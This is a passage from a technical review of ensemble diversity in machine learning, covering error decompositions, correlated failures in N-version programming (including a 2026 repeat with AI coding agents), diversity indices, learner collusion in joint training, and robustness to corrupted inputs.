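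Krogh and Vedelsby saw an advantage in ambiguity not depending on labels, since an operator can measure it on unlabelled data. It can also serve as a limited alarm. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' mean squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. If the members had a mean squared error of 6.5 when last checked against labels, and their ambiguity on new inputs is 9, they must be doing worse on the new inputs. But as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, low ambiguity does not imply low error. And even when ambiguity exceeds the members' earlier error, the ensemble may not have got worse, because the members' errors may still cancel.

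They used the same inequality to decide which examples to label. Five networks learned a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. At each step the researchers drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the highest ambiguity to the training data. Averaged over 40 runs, this gave a lower error than adding random inputs, and the results varied less between runs. So ambiguity can help find the inputs on which members are wrong, at least when all the inputs come from one source.

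Deliberately raising the ambiguity term in the decomposition usually changes the members' errors too. Krogh and Vedelsby withheld different examples from each network, which made the networks differ more but left each with less to learn from. With 200 examples, withholding 40 from each network gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple linear model exactly and found that a large ensemble does best when its members over-fit (fit the noise in their training data). Over-fitting increases each member's error, but averaging the members' predictions removes much of the increase.

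### The floor that correlation sets

Adding members helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each member's prediction varies randomly around the same mean with variance σ², and any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of L members contains L variances and L(L − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², all divided by L². This simplifies to:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

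This is a special case of a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, which Wood and colleagues compare with their own. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of σ².

| Correlation ρ | 1 member | 5 members | 20 members | Limit for many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.145 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.9 |

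When members are positively correlated, adding more of them cannot reduce the ensemble's variance below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members does no better than two independent ones.

Ambiguity measures the part of the variance that averaging removes. Under the same assumptions, its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/L), the members' variance minus the variance of their average. The variance that remains adds to the ensemble's error. Ten members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0 have an expected ambiguity of 0.9, and the variance of their average is 0.1. If they become both noisier and more alike, with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the expected ambiguity is still 0.9, but the variance of the average is 1.1, eleven times as large.

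The formula also leaves out bias, which here means error that all members share on average. If every member tends to predict 2 too high, their average also tends to be 2 too high, however many members there are.

### The bias-variance-diversity decomposition

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of trained models. Wood and colleagues extended it to all the models that the same training procedure could have produced from different random samples of data. Each member then has a central prediction, around which its actual predictions scatter from one training run to the next. Their result is:

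expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. Bias is the loss of a member's central prediction measured against that best predictor. Variance is the scatter around the central prediction, and diversity is the expected ambiguity.

The decomposition holds for a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each is defined by a strictly convex curve, and the loss is how far the curve lies above its tangent at the prediction, measured at the true value. For example, if the curve is q², the prediction is 0.3 and the true value is 1, then the curve is at 1 and the tangent is at 0.51, so the loss is 0.49, which is the squared error. Other curves give the Poisson loss for counts, the Itakura-Saito loss for positive quantities, and cross-entropy, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the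 probability it gave to the correct class.

The diversity term is independent of the labels only if the ensemble combines its members' predictions in the way that matches the loss. The matching combination is the ordinary average for squared error, the geometric mean for the Poisson loss, and the harmonic mean for the Itakura-Saito loss. For cross-entropy, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Many ensembles of neural networks are scored by cross-entropy but take the ordinary average of the probabilities, so their diversity term depends on the labels. If two members give class A probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97, the rescaled geometric mean is 0.90 and the ordinary average is 0.835.

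| Correct class | Mean loss of the members | Reduction with the geometric mean | Reduction with the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| B | 2.36 | 0.085 | 0.553 |

With the geometric mean, the ensemble improves on its members by the same amount whichever class is correct, so an operator can compute the improvement without labels. With the ordinary average, the improvement depends on the label, and is about 40 times as large if the answer is B. Wood and colleagues prove that the ordinary average, like the geometric mean, never does worse than the members' mean loss.

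Diversity is subtracted in the decomposition, but increasing it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. In an ensemble whose members are all of the same kind, diversity can't exceed the average variance, so it can be high only if each member is unstable. In Wood and colleagues' example using images of handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but performed worse because its members had higher bias and variance.

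They also show when diversity tracks the gain from combining models. When they changed only the number of members, bias and variance stayed constant, and diversity accounted for more than 99% of the variation (r²) in how far the ensemble's error rate fell below its members' average. When they fixed the ensemble at ten decision trees and varied the trees' depth, that share fell to about 59%. Retraining or updating a real system is more like the second experiment, since it changes the members along with their diversity.

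Bias remains after diversity has cancelled most of the variance. On Californian house prices, Wood and colleagues' ensemble of 30 full-depth trees had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias, so more trees of the same kind could hardly have improved it. Combining different kinds of model can reduce the error further, because their central predictions differ and their biases partly cancel.

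The framework does not cover mixtures of experts, where a learned router chooses or weights the members for each input. The ambiguity decomposition still holds at each input, but if the router gives all the weight to one member, ambiguity is zero however well that member performs. Ambiguity therefore does not help detect siloing in these systems.

### Why voting is different

A majority vote is normally scored by 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is not a Bregman divergence, and the guarantee that combining never hurts disappears. Suppose three members answer A, A and B, so the vote is A:

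| Correct answer | Mean error of the members | Error of the vote | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, one member in three dissents, but whether the dissent helps, hurts or makes no difference depends on the correct answer. Wood and colleagues prove that, under 0/1 loss, the difference between the members' mean error and the ensemble's error depends on the labels, whatever rule combines the answers.

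For two classes, they also show that this difference is exactly good diversity minus bad diversity, as Brown and Kuncheva define them. An operator without labels can therefore tell how much the models disagree, but not whether the disagreement reduces error.

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, give the extreme example of an ensemble in which 75% of the members always answer 1 and the other 25% always answer 2. Two members drawn at random disagree 37.5% of the time, whatever the correct answers are. But the majority vote's error is 0 if the correct answer is always 1, 50% if it is 1 for half the inputs, and 100% if it is always 2.

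### Independent versions that fail together

Independent construction does not guarantee independent errors. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for software in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote. The proof needs only the chance W that a newly written version fails on a given input. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on that input with probability W². Averaging over inputs gives:

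chance that both fail = (average of W)² + variance of W

If failures were independent, only the first term would appear. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, and independently written versions then fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose each version fails half the time on a hard 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest, so its overall error rate is 5%. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs, but the true figure is 2.5%. A vote among three versions would have an error rate of about 0.7% under independence, but its actual rate is 5%, the same as a single version's, because the vote also fails half the time on the hard inputs. Adding more versions does not change this.

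The teams in this model never communicate or copy each other, so Knight and Leveson's later experiment with independently written programs is an important test of the idea. The same reasoning applies to neural networks trained separately from random starting weights, if some inputs are hard for all of them. The difficulty index from Kuncheva and Whitaker's list estimates the variance of W. In a large ensemble, this index is the amount by which double faults exceed the number expected under independence.

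The result assumes that all versions come from the same process. If two teams use methods that tend to fail on different inputs, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose one method fails only on one tenth of inputs, half the time, and the other fails only on a different tenth, also half the time. A version built by one method then never fails on the same input as a version built by the other. This is the argument for mixing different kinds of model instead of training more copies of one kind.

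### Diversity and margins

Tang and colleagues used the margin to look for a link between diversity and accuracy on new data. On a given input, the margin is the share of members that are right minus the share that are wrong, so a vote between two classes is right when the margin is positive. Schapire and colleagues had shown in 1998 that larger margins on the training data lower the upper bound on an ensemble's error on new data.

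If the members' mean accuracy is p, the average margin is 2p − 1, and the minimum margin can't exceed the average. The two are equal only when the same number of members is right on every input, which is also the condition for maximum diversity on the six indices that Tang and colleagues analysed. So at a fixed mean accuracy, maximising diversity also maximises the minimum margin.

The highest possible minimum margin can still be negative. In the siloed ensemble described earlier, each member is right only on its own third of the inputs, so the margin is −1/3 everywhere. No ensemble with the same mean accuracy has a higher minimum margin.

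Another difficulty is that the theorem applies only at the maximum, which most ensembles can't reach. With five members and a mean accuracy of 0.7, for instance, 3.5 members would have to be right on each input. Below the maximum, more diversity can go with a smaller minimum margin, because the indices depend on the sum of the squared numbers of wrong members, while the minimum margin depends only on the worst input. Two ensembles of five members, each tested on eight inputs, show the difference:

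| | Ensemble X | Ensemble Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members wrong on each input | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disagreement | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Minimum margin | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 100% | 87.5% |

Y scores higher on all six diversity indices, but X has the better vote. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in 10,000 randomly generated ensembles with equal mean accuracy, where diversity and minimum margin tended to rise together, but not consistently.

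They also tried using the indices to build ensembles. On each of 11 datasets they trained 300 classifiers, started with the one with the lowest training error, and kept adding whichever classifier most increased diversity until they had 150. The resulting ensembles beat a single classifier of the same type on only two datasets. On a heart-disease dataset, selecting by disagreement gave an error of 26.2%, compared with 16.4% for the single classifier. The rule for adding classifiers did not use their accuracy, so the experiment tested maximising diversity alone, which the theorem gives no reason to do.

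Margins on training data are also less useful for modern neural networks, which often classify every training example correctly. All the training margins are then 1 and disagreement on the training data is 0, so neither number can be used to tell a good ensemble from a bad one.

### Disagreement relative to error

Without any assumptions, the vote's error can be as much as twice the members' mean error, because the vote is wrong only when at least half the members are wrong. For example, if 51 of 100 members are wrong on half the inputs and nobody is wrong on the rest, the members' mean error is 25.5% and the vote's error is 50%.

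Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, rule out such cases with a condition they call competence. Let W now be the share of the ensemble's members that are wrong on an input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2, inputs with W from t up to just below 1/2 are at least as common as inputs with W from 1/2 to 1 − t. Roughly, the correct answer must win narrow votes at least as often as it loses equally narrow ones. They prove that a competent ensemble's vote is never less accurate than its members are on average.

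To find out how much better it is, they compare two ratios. The ensemble improvement rate is the share of the members' mean error that voting removes. The disagreement-error ratio is the average disagreement divided by the members' mean error. For a competent ensemble and K classes:

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K

With two classes, this means the improvement rate lies between the ratio minus 1 and the ratio itself. If the members' mean error is 10% and they disagree on 5% of inputs, the ratio is 0.5, and voting can at best halve the error. If they disagree on 15%, the ratio is 1.5, and voting at least halves the error. The guarantee weakens as classes are added. With ten classes, a ratio of 1.5 guarantees only that the error falls from 10% to at most 9%.

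The same amount of disagreement can therefore mean a large gain for accurate members and a small one for inaccurate members. The ratio corrects for part of the capability confound, but computing it requires labels, as does checking competence. The siloed ensemble fails the competence condition because two thirds of its members are wrong on every input. An ensemble in which each member is wrong only on its own third of the inputs has the same disagreement but satisfies the condition.

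Theisen and colleagues found competence in all the ensembles they checked on held-out data. The ratio and the improvement rate correlated at 0.96 or higher in six of eight experimental settings and at about 0.8 in the other two. Some of this correlation may come from dividing both quantities by the same mean error. The slope also differed between model types on the same dataset, so the ratio alone does not determine the gain.

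Ensembles of neural networks that fit their training data perfectly often had ratios below 1 and gained little from voting. The same was true of sets of 25 fine-tuned BERT language models on all seven language tasks tested. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, still benefited from voting when they fit their training data perfectly. A low ratio can therefore be normal for an ensemble of large neural networks, so an alarm set to go off below 1 would sound even when nothing was wrong.

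Kim and colleagues tightened these bounds using polarisation, which they define as the share of inputs on which more than half the members are wrong, divided by the average of W². It ranges from 0 to 4, and smaller values give tighter bounds on the vote's error. They conjecture that it stays below 4/3 for separately trained networks that fit their training data perfectly. All but one of the models they tested were consistent with this, and polarisation changed little on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. That stability would be useful if it held under larger shifts, but it is not guaranteed. In their own example of members who always give the same answers, polarisation rises from 0 to 1.6 when the correct answer changes from 1 to 2 on half the inputs, even though the members stay the same.

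### From a relation to a forecast

All these results relate diversity to error on one distribution of inputs, and they show a benefit from diversity only when the members' mean error is held fixed. They can support some predictions. Kim and colleagues, for example, used three networks to estimate the vote's error for larger ensembles and came close to the true values on several image datasets. But they were predicting the effect of adding members while the data stay the same, and an early warning has to work when the data or the members change.

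Return to the three software versions that each fail half the time on a hard 10% of inputs. Suppose those inputs become harder, so that each version now fails on 90% of them, and the other inputs stay easy:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each version | 5% | 9% |
| Pairwise disagreement (one right, one wrong) | 5% | 1.8% |
| Error of the vote | 5% | 9.7% |

Disagreement falls by almost two thirds while the vote's error nearly doubles. If the failure rate on those inputs had instead risen from 10% to 50%, disagreement would have risen from 1.8% to 5%, along with the error. Members disagree most when each is right about half the time, so disagreement first rises and then falls as inputs get harder. A rise or fall in disagreement is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether the ensemble has become better or worse.

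Inferring error from disagreement alone requires a further assumption, such as calibration, which means that the ensemble's confidence matches how often it is right. That assumption can fail when the data change. Mathematics can prove what follows from the assumption, but only measurements on real systems can show whether it holds.

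## Experiments on diversity and accuracy

The best-known test of whether independently built systems fail independently used ordinary software. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* examined N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

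Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers drew a different 200 for each program, because using the same cases could have removed the same mistakes from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on only about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

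Every shared mistake in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain them. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but not always at the limited precision the task required. Eckhardt and Lee's proof predicts joint failures of this kind, because it assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

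Voting can still be useful despite this result, as Knight and Leveson themselves pointed out. Their published counts of inputs on which two programs failed, three failed, and so on are enough to calculate how votes would have gone. If a vote counts as wrong when at least two of three programs fail, the average across all possible groups of three is about 37 failures per million inputs, compared with 702 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for groups would have been about 1. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of 19, but left about 34 times as many as there would have been with independent failures.

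### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They had 23 language models, running in five agent systems, write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

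| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often individually, but votes among them failed more often. The two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, so the comparison is rough. Still, it shows that better members do not guarantee a better vote if their remaining errors coincide.

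The groups also varied widely around the average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have failed on more than 400 inputs each, on average, which is slightly worse than a typical single program, so voting did not help them.

Mixing programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted the inputs with joint failures separately for each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 such inputs in total, at least 416 of them made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of theirs came from flaws in the specification. Whatever the cause, measuring the diversity of these programs by counting languages would have greatly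 overestimated the protection it gave.

### Correlations across many ensembles

Knight and Leveson counted joint failures directly. A useful diversity index should also track how much an ensemble gains from voting, and Kuncheva and Whitaker tested this for their ten indices in four experiments. The table gives absolute rank correlations because some indices fall as diversity rises.

| Experiment | Number of ensembles | Outcome | Rank correlation with the indices |
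|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outputs with a chosen Q | 315 in each of six settings | Gain over the best member | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All possible outputs at accuracy 0.6 | 563 | Accuracy of the vote | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast cancer data | 14,700 | Gain over the best member | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Bagging and random classifiers | 500 in each of six settings | Accuracy of the ensemble | 0.08 to 0.30 (averages) |

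In the simulation, Kuncheva and Whitaker generated records of right and wrong answers for ensembles of three, five or nine members. The members all had an accuracy of about 0.6 or 0.7, and every pair in an ensemble had roughly the same Q. The ensembles covered the achievable range of Q about evenly. Under these conditions, all ten indices predicted the gain from voting almost perfectly. The ensembles that did worse than their best member all had errors that were positively related but not identical. Identical members avoid this loss because their vote always matches each member's answer.

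Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three members can each be right on 18 of 30 inputs. This kept each member's accuracy at 0.6 but allowed some pairs to be more closely related than others. The indices' correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to about 0.5 for nine of them and to 0.74 for coincident failure diversity. The ensemble used earlier to check the identities is one of the 563. Its members' errors are negatively correlated, but the vote's accuracy is only 0.57, lower than any member's.

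They also found that each index has a threshold above which voting is sure to help. In this set-up, the threshold for disagreement is 0.533. Members with independent errors would have a disagreement of only 0.48, so separately trained models rarely reach the threshold.

In the breast cancer experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measurements of tumour cells among three classifiers in every possible way, using two sets of group sizes and two types of classifier. They trained the classifiers on half of the 569 patients and tested them on the other half. The classifiers in each ensemble now differed in accuracy, and the correlations between the indices and the majority-vote gain fell to between 0.17 and 0.38. No correlation exceeded 0.47 with seven other ways of combining the outputs.

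The last experiment used ensembles of nine classifiers on recordings of speech sounds and on an artificial dataset. Some ensembles were built by bagging, and others consisted of random classifiers that only had to do better than always guessing the most common class. The average correlation between the diversity indices and the ensemble's accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30. Among ensembles whose members had the same mean accuracy, those with a lower Q did not have visibly more accurate votes.

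The correlation weakened from the first experiment to the last partly because the range of diversity narrowed. Kuncheva and Whitaker note that if they had generated the simulated outputs at random, most values of Q would have been close to 0, and the correlation might not have appeared. Real classifiers also cover a narrow range. *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers* (Shipp and Kuncheva, 2002) reports that Q in the breast cancer ensembles ran from 0.30 to 0.99, so none had negatively related errors. Voting also raised or lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

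A weak correlation over a narrow range of diversity doesn't prove that diversity is irrelevant. But an ensemble in use will usually stay within a narrow range too, at least until something goes badly wrong, and an alarm should go off before then. The simulation's near-perfect correlations are therefore a poor guide to how an alarm would perform.

### Indices that already contain accuracy

Shipp and Kuncheva looked for indices that would track accuracy on more than one dataset. They added 560 ensembles trained on diabetes data and compared the ten indices with the accuracy of several combination methods. Only the double-fault rate and the difficulty index had a correlation stronger than 0.3 with the vote's accuracy on both datasets. The correlation for the double-fault rate was −0.42 on the breast cancer data and −0.57 on the diabetes data, and for the difficulty index it was −0.60 and −0.42.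 Coincident failure diversity had the strongest correlation on the diabetes data, at 0.65, but reached only 0.24 on the breast cancer data.

Shipp and Kuncheva suspected that the two indices succeeded because they are not purely measures of diversity. The identities given earlier support this, since they show that at a given level of disagreement, both indices fall as the members become more accurate (for difficulty, provided the members are right more than half the time).

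Kuncheva and Whitaker provide a more direct check on the breast cancer data by comparing the same two indices with the gain from voting instead of its accuracy. Both correlations change sign, to 0.18 for the double-fault rate and 0.35 for difficulty, so ensembles that looked less diverse by these indices tended to gain more. Shipp and Kuncheva used ordinary correlation and Kuncheva and Whitaker used rank correlation, but this difference is unlikely to explain a reversal in both indices. The likely reason is that weak members raise both indices and lower the vote's accuracy, but also leave the vote more room to improve on them. An operator who found that a rising double-fault rate predicts lower accuracy would therefore mostly be detecting weak members.

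These experiments are more than 20 years old and used very simple classifiers, but similar results still appear. *A Diversity-optimized Deep Ensemble Approach for Accurate Plant Leaf Disease Detection* (2025) compares several diversity indices with the accuracy of neural-network ensembles that diagnose plant diseases from photographs. The correlation with accuracy was 0.41 for generalised diversity but −0.42 for binary disagreement, so ensembles whose members disagreed more tended to be less accurate. At a given level of disagreement, generalised diversity is higher when the members are more accurate. The paper's new index had the highest correlation, 0.55, though an independent test would be more convincing.

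The same difficulty affects measures of how much a single member contributes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studies teams of AI models that forecast events, and ranks each model by how much worse the next-best team is without it. The paper treats this difference as the empirical counterpart of the model's contribution to diversity, but a model can also be hard to replace because it is accurate. Kim's 2026 audit of language-model votes controls for accuracy for this reason.

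### Pushing members apart during training

Researchers have to change an ensemble's diversity deliberately to learn what effect that has, because correlations across ensembles can also reflect other differences between them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* with 574 ensembles of neural networks, most of which had four members and classified images.

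In one set of experiments, researchers tested four versions of a training loss term that either pushed the ensemble members' predictions apart or pulled them together. One version used the variance of the probabilities the members gave to the correct class. Two used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart probability distributions are. The fourth used the Jensen gap, which is the members' mean loss minus the ensemble's loss. All four changed diversity on test images in the intended direction, but the effect on accuracy depended on network size.

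| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing members apart | Better than normal training in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in 29% |
| Pulling members together | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles, no change in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a normally trained ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of test images correctly. A moderate push towards diversity lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong push lowered it to 70.2%.

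Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. Their average is 0.98, the ensemble's cross-entropy loss is 0.02 and the Jensen gap is 0. These predictions can differ much only if at least one of them gets worse. If one member's probability drops to 0.60, the Jensen gap rises to 0.02, but the average falls to 0.885 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.12.

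This matters because a normally trained ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the extra term increased diversity most. The same was true of small networks, but they make more uncertain and wrong predictions, which can benefit from diversity. Two further experiments fit this explanation. Encouraging diversity did help large networks that predict numbers, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It also harmed large classifiers less when their training discouraged very confident predictions.

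It is less clear why discouraging diversity among large networks is harmless and occasionally helpful. Abe and colleagues hypothesize that it reduces variance in much the same way as making the networks larger.

These experiments measure the effect of a training method that changes both the members' diversity and their accuracy. A second set of experiments came closer to isolating the effect of diversity. It grouped existing networks of similar quality into nearly 1,500 ensembles of mixed architectures and compared them with ensembles of a single architecture. When the members' average loss was the same, the mixed ensembles were usually more diverse and slightly better. The link between those two advantages follows from the definition of the Jensen gap. The experimental finding is that mixing architectures increases the gap, but that the benefit is small compared with that of using better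 networks. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions.

In random forests, by contrast, the best forest was also the most diverse. As the researchers made the networks in an ensemble wider or deeper, the ensemble kept improving, while its diversity first rose and then fell. For one simple type of classifier, diversity peaked at about the size at which a single member could fit all its training data.

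The fall in diversity after that point is a problem for monitoring. If an operator replaces the members of an ensemble with larger and better networks, the index may drop sharply while the ensemble improves, setting off a false alarm for collapse. The results date from 2023, and even the large networks in that study are much smaller than current language models, so the turning point may not apply to them. But anyone who sets a fixed threshold for diversity should at least reset it whenever the members change.

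### Learner collusion

Another way to encourage diversity is to train all the members together. Engineers normally train each network on its own loss and combine the networks afterwards, which is called independent training. In joint training, they minimise the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction, because that is the prediction they will use. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that joint training was 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than independent training for all eight network architectures tested on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

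The decomposition of ensemble error explains how this can happen. The ensemble's loss is the members' mean loss minus their diversity, so joint training gives credit for diversity and independent training does not. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members both predict 10. Now add 5 to one prediction and subtract 5 from the other:

1. The average is still 10, so the ensemble's squared error is still 0.
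2. Each member is now off by 5, so the members' mean squared error rises from 0 to 25.
3. Their ambiguity also rises from 0 to 25, although neither member has learned anything that the other doesn't know.
4. Independent training penalises the change by 25. In joint training, the credit for diversity cancels the penalty exactly.

Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The networks have no intentions, of course. The term means that their errors become large but cancel one another, because the training loss no longer keeps each member close to the truth. By multiplying the diversity term by a weight β, the researchers could move gradually from one kind of training to the other. In the example, the offsets then change the training loss by 25(1 − β):

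| Weight on diversity (β) | Change in training loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent training) | +25 |
| 0.5 | +12.5 |
| 1 (joint training) | 0 |
| 1.1 | −2.5 |

With any weight above 1, larger offsets always give a lower loss, so training can increase them without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove this for a wide class of loss functions.

The experiments tested for collusion in ensembles that predict numbers from tables of data. Diversity on test data rose sharply as β approached 1. On a weather dataset, it rose from about 0.02 to about 2.5, while the ensemble's mean squared error stayed between roughly 0.11 and 0.13. The members' predictions were therefore much further from one another than their average was from the true values.

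The researchers then removed the simplest kind of offset by subtracting from each member's predictions their average difference from the ensemble's. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but at β = 1 it typically removed about half of the diversity. They also deleted 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training. This made little difference at low β, but near β = 1 the error rose sharply because the deleted members no longer cancelled the errors of the remaining ones.

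Cancellation on the training data did not lead to the same accuracy on new data. On the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training produced a much larger gap between training loss and test loss. Most of the damage occurred as β approached 1, so a small weight on diversity may be safe. Like Abe and colleagues' study, this work covers image classifiers and tabular data, so it does not show how large language models would behave.

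A diversity index used for monitoring becomes much harder to interpret once engineers have used it, or something closely related, as a training target. A high value may mean that the members make usefully different errors, or only that training has given them opposite offsets. Such offsets can arise even if nobody chooses to maximise diversity, because any training on the squared error of the averaged prediction fully rewards ambiguity. Measuring the index on fresh data does not solve the problem, because the offsets persist there and keep the index high.

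Subtracting each member's constant offset is a useful partial check that needs no labels, but it can't detect offsets that vary from input to input. To detect those, an operator would have to remove members and measure the error on labelled data. This second test is also relevant to siloing because it shows whether the ensemble can cope with losing a member. In these experiments, the ensembles that coped worst had the highest ambiguity, so an alarm triggered only by low diversity would not have gone off.

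## Experiments on corrupted, shifted and adversarial inputs

The experiments so far used test data much like the training data. In use, an ensemble also meets blurred photographs, data from unfamiliar sources and inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. A diversity index would be valuable here if operators could measure it on ordinary data and use it to predict how much accuracy the ensemble will lose on such inputs. To show this, researchers have to compare ensembles whose members are equally accurate, measure diversity before introducing these inputs, and check the result on ensembles they did not use to find it.

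They also have to separate accuracy from robustness. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) gives the accuracy of a single network, an ordinary ensemble and a cheaper kind of ensemble, built by adding random noise to a network's weights, on images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Subtracting the accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images from the accuracy on clean ones gives the loss:

| | Clean images | Most severe corruption | Points lost |
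|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.7% | 53.5% | 36.1 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 91.6% | 56.1% | 35.5 |
| Noise-based ensemble (normal noise) | 91.3% | 55.1% | 36.2 |
| Noise-based ensemble (uniform noise) | 91.5% | 54.6% | 36.9 |

The ordinary ensemble is more accurate than the single network on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption lowers its accuracy almost as much, so most of its lead on corrupted images was already present on clean ones.

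### Ensembles compared with equally accurate single models

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles have any robustness beyond what their accuracy on familiar data predicts. Among single networks, accuracy on shifted data closely follows a linear trend with accuracy on familiar data. If that trend predicts 73% accuracy on shifted data for a network with 92% on familiar data, an ensemble with 92% on familiar data is "effectively robust" only if it scores above 73% on shifted data.

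The researchers drew such lines from 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, and trained more networks to build ensembles of four. The shifted data included newly collected test images and images from a different source. The ensembles fell on the same lines as the single networks, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Measures that use the predicted probabilities gave the same result.

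Mixing architectures did not make ensembles effectively robust either. Abe and colleagues sorted the existing networks into groups of similar accuracy and formed ensembles by drawing four at random from each group, so that the members differed in design but not much in accuracy. They also tested three methods that use less computation by approximating an ensemble with a single network, and none was effectively robust.

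Diversity still helped in these experiments, because it made the ensemble more accurate than its members on both kinds of data. But an operator who knows the ensemble's accuracy on familiar data has already counted that benefit. The study did not rank ensembles by a diversity index, so the more diverse ones could still sit slightly above the line. It also did not include networks deliberately trained to differ from one another. *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch) points out that independently trained networks can be expected to fail together.

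### Image corruptions and different kinds of diversity

Rosales and colleagues began with single networks, and their results show that accuracy on clean images does not always predict robustness. Three networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet lost very different amounts under a corruption called "Lines":

| Network | Clean images | "Lines" corruption | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b7 | 74.8% | 51.1% | 23.7 |
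| ResNet50, ordinary training | 75.9% | 35.0% | 40.9 |
| ResNet50, self-supervised training | 75.3% | 21.8% | 53.5 |

The researchers conclude that architecture matters more for robustness than size or accuracy. But the two ResNet50 networks share an architecture, so the training method evidently matters too. Either way, something other than accuracy determines part of the loss, and a good index might capture it.

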